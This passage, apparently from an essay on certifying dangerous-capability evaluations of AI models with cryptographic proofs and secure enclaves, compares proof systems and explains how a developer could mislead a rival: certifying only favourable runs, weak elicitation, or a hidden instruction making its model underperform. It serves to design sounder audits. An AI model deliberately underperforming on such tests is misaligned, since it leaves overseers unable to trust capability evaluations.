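| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | Main operations for 512 tokens | 2.2 minutes | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 1.5 minutes | No |
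| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion | 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes |

These times come from different hardware and cover different work, so they are more useful for showing progress than for ranking the systems. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the next token after a passage of text, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At the speed Solberg reports, 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU.

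Sable can check long written answers. A thousand replies of 4,096 tokens would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost $64, far less than delaying a release would cost. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them, the number produced by twenty such tests, would reveal the weights of a private model.

The leading developers do not publish their models' sizes, so it is hard to say how far this is from the largest models of 2026. The 401-billion-weight model in the table is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in 2025. It uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, so the proof takes much less computation than the model's full size suggests.

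Length is another limit. FlashProve's results are for passages of 1,024 tokens, and Sable's go up to 16,384. An AI agent trying to break into a network may write far more than that. The proof would also have to cover the computers under attack. South and colleagues found a similar difficulty with programming tests, where keeping the code a model writes secret would require proving both that the model wrote it and that it ran correctly.

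### The copy that the proof describes

AI models normally use rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can differ slightly from one machine to another. Proof systems need exact results, so Sable and FlashProve prove what a whole-number copy of the model does.

Sable's copy of the 32-billion-weight model predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. One different token can change the rest of the output, but Sable's copies of two other models still scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

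Song considers the copy a fundamental problem for commercial services, because customers use the original. The problem matters less for a test, because A can run the test on the copy itself. If the copy can break into a hardened system, A has a model with that ability, but if the copy fails, the conversion may have weakened it.

Song's system checks random samples of the calculations that the original model performed. Under its default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the work and still pass. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes another sampled proof that takes milliseconds to produce, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights to the recipient.

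### Which model took the test

A proof of a score shows that some model achieved it. A developer could train a model on the test's answers and use its high score to raise a false alarm.

Liang and colleagues prevent the developer from adjusting its model to fit the test questions by having the auditor choose them last, after the auditor has decided how to score the test and the developer has committed to the model's weights. But their method scores a model by how well it predicts chosen text or answers set questions, so it would not cover most hacking tests.

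The same order does not stop a developer from hiding a severe ability. A could commit to a weak model, or give its real model a hidden instruction to do badly. The instruction would not change the weights, so their fingerprint would still match. The certificate must therefore cover the instructions and tools as well as the weights. In Song's system, the developer commits to its hidden instructions and to the rule for choosing each token.

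### Certifying only the favourable run

Even a perfect certificate can mislead B if A chooses which run to certify. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same test can give different results. Suppose a severe model crosses the danger threshold in 40% of independent runs and a mild one never does. A wants B to launch, so it runs the test five times and certifies only a run that stayed below the threshold. If the model is severe, the chance of at least one such run is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%.

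Suppose B initially puts the chance of a severe ability at 0.5 and, as in the worked example, launches if its estimate is below 0.4.

| Runs | Chance that a severe model has a favourable run | B's correct estimate if A shows only a favourable run | B's correct estimate if A shows every run and all are favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.48 | 0.18 |
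| 5 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.07 |

If B sees one certificate and assumes that A ran the test once, it lowers its estimate to 0.38 and launches. But if A ran the test five times and picked which run to show, the certificate is almost no evidence, and B should have waited. Five favourable runs would be strong evidence if A had done no others, because a severe model would produce all five less than 8% of the time.

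A developer that wants to raise a false alarm can do the same. If a mild model crosses the threshold by luck in 5% of runs, A has a 64% chance of getting at least one alarming result in 20 runs.

Better cryptography would not solve this, because every certificate is genuine and A discards the ones it does not show. Song's system accounts for a different tactic, in which a developer abandons proofs and tries again in the hope of getting a false one accepted.

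### Committing to every run

Medical researchers often register a trial's plan before they start, which makes it harder to leave out unwelcome results. A and B could combine the same idea with commitments and attestation:

1. A and an outside assessor agree on the tests, instructions, tools, number of runs and danger threshold. A publishes fingerprints of this plan and of the model.
2. Somebody other than A then supplies the random numbers that determine the model's word choices.
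3. The enclave numbers each run and logs it at the start, so that an abandoned run leaves a visible gap.
4. A certifies the results of all the planned runs together, and B counts a missing run as unfavourable to A.

The random numbers have to come after the commitment. If A knew them earlier, it could try the runs in private and pick a plan that gave the result it wanted. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* already publishes an attestation when it starts, before it receives the model, so its log would show some abandoned sessions. Numbering the runs would be an addition to that design.

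Advance plans and complete reporting would be a large change from current practice. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment. Only one met Navaie's standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, but researchers publishing papers had less to hide than a company with an alarming result.

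A may not want to show anyone its plan, because the questions in it could be dangerous or reveal how its staff get the most out of the model. It could leave the plan with a trusted third party, but third parties can leak. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells how Goethe left the secret minimum price for one of his works with his lawyer, who told the publisher.

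Canetti and colleagues show that a seller can instead commit to hidden rules for a sale, prove that the rules have certain properties, and later prove that the outcome followed from them, all without revealing the rules. A could use the same approach to prove that its hidden plan required five runs of every test and that it reported every run. But it could not prove mathematically that the questions were a good measure of danger, so B would need the opinion of somebody who had read them.

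### What the certificate leaves open

A can follow the plan and still get a low score if the plan uses weak elicitation. Suppose its instructions and tools bring out a severe ability in only 10% of runs instead of 40%. There is then a 59% chance that none of the five runs shows the ability. If none does and B assumes the 40% rate, B lowers its estimate of the probability that the model has the ability from 0.5 to 0.07, when the correct figure is 0.37. Committing to the plan at least gives an assessor a fixed record of the methods, so A can't later claim to have tried harder.

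The certificate also applies only to the version that A tested. Any further training changes the fingerprint, even if it barely changes what the model can do, so A would need a new certificate for each version. Checking fingerprints at release would show whether A had substituted a different model, but it would not reveal a more powerful model that A uses only internally.

Finally, A may never start the certified test. It can run the test on its own computers first, see that the model often crosses the threshold, and decide not to repeat it in the enclave. No log of certified runs would show this. But if A has agreed to certify every new model by a set date, B can treat a missing certificate as a sign that the model may have crossed the threshold.

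### Proofs that spread the danger

The most convincing proof of a dangerous ability is often dangerous itself. If developer A shows developer B a working attack on a piece of software, B has the attack, and so does anyone who steals it from B. The same applies to instructions for making a pathogen.

A certified score avoids much of this, because B learns how well the model did without seeing what it wrote. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* similarly publishes scores but not attack prompts, though it doesn't use cryptography.

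A category such as "severe" reveals even less than a score, because it does not show how far past the threshold A's model is. It also does not reveal the method behind the finding, so A would not need B to promise not to copy it. But the certificate could still make B hurry.

A summary can also hide a dangerous result. South and colleagues give the example of a facial-recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. A model that fails 39 hacking tests but passes the one that matters most has an average score of 2.5%. The category should therefore depend on the model's most dangerous result rather than its average.

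Knowing only the category also does little to help B find the same ability in its own model. A could send a fuller description of the tests to an assessor that works with both companies, and report any software flaws to the people who can fix them.
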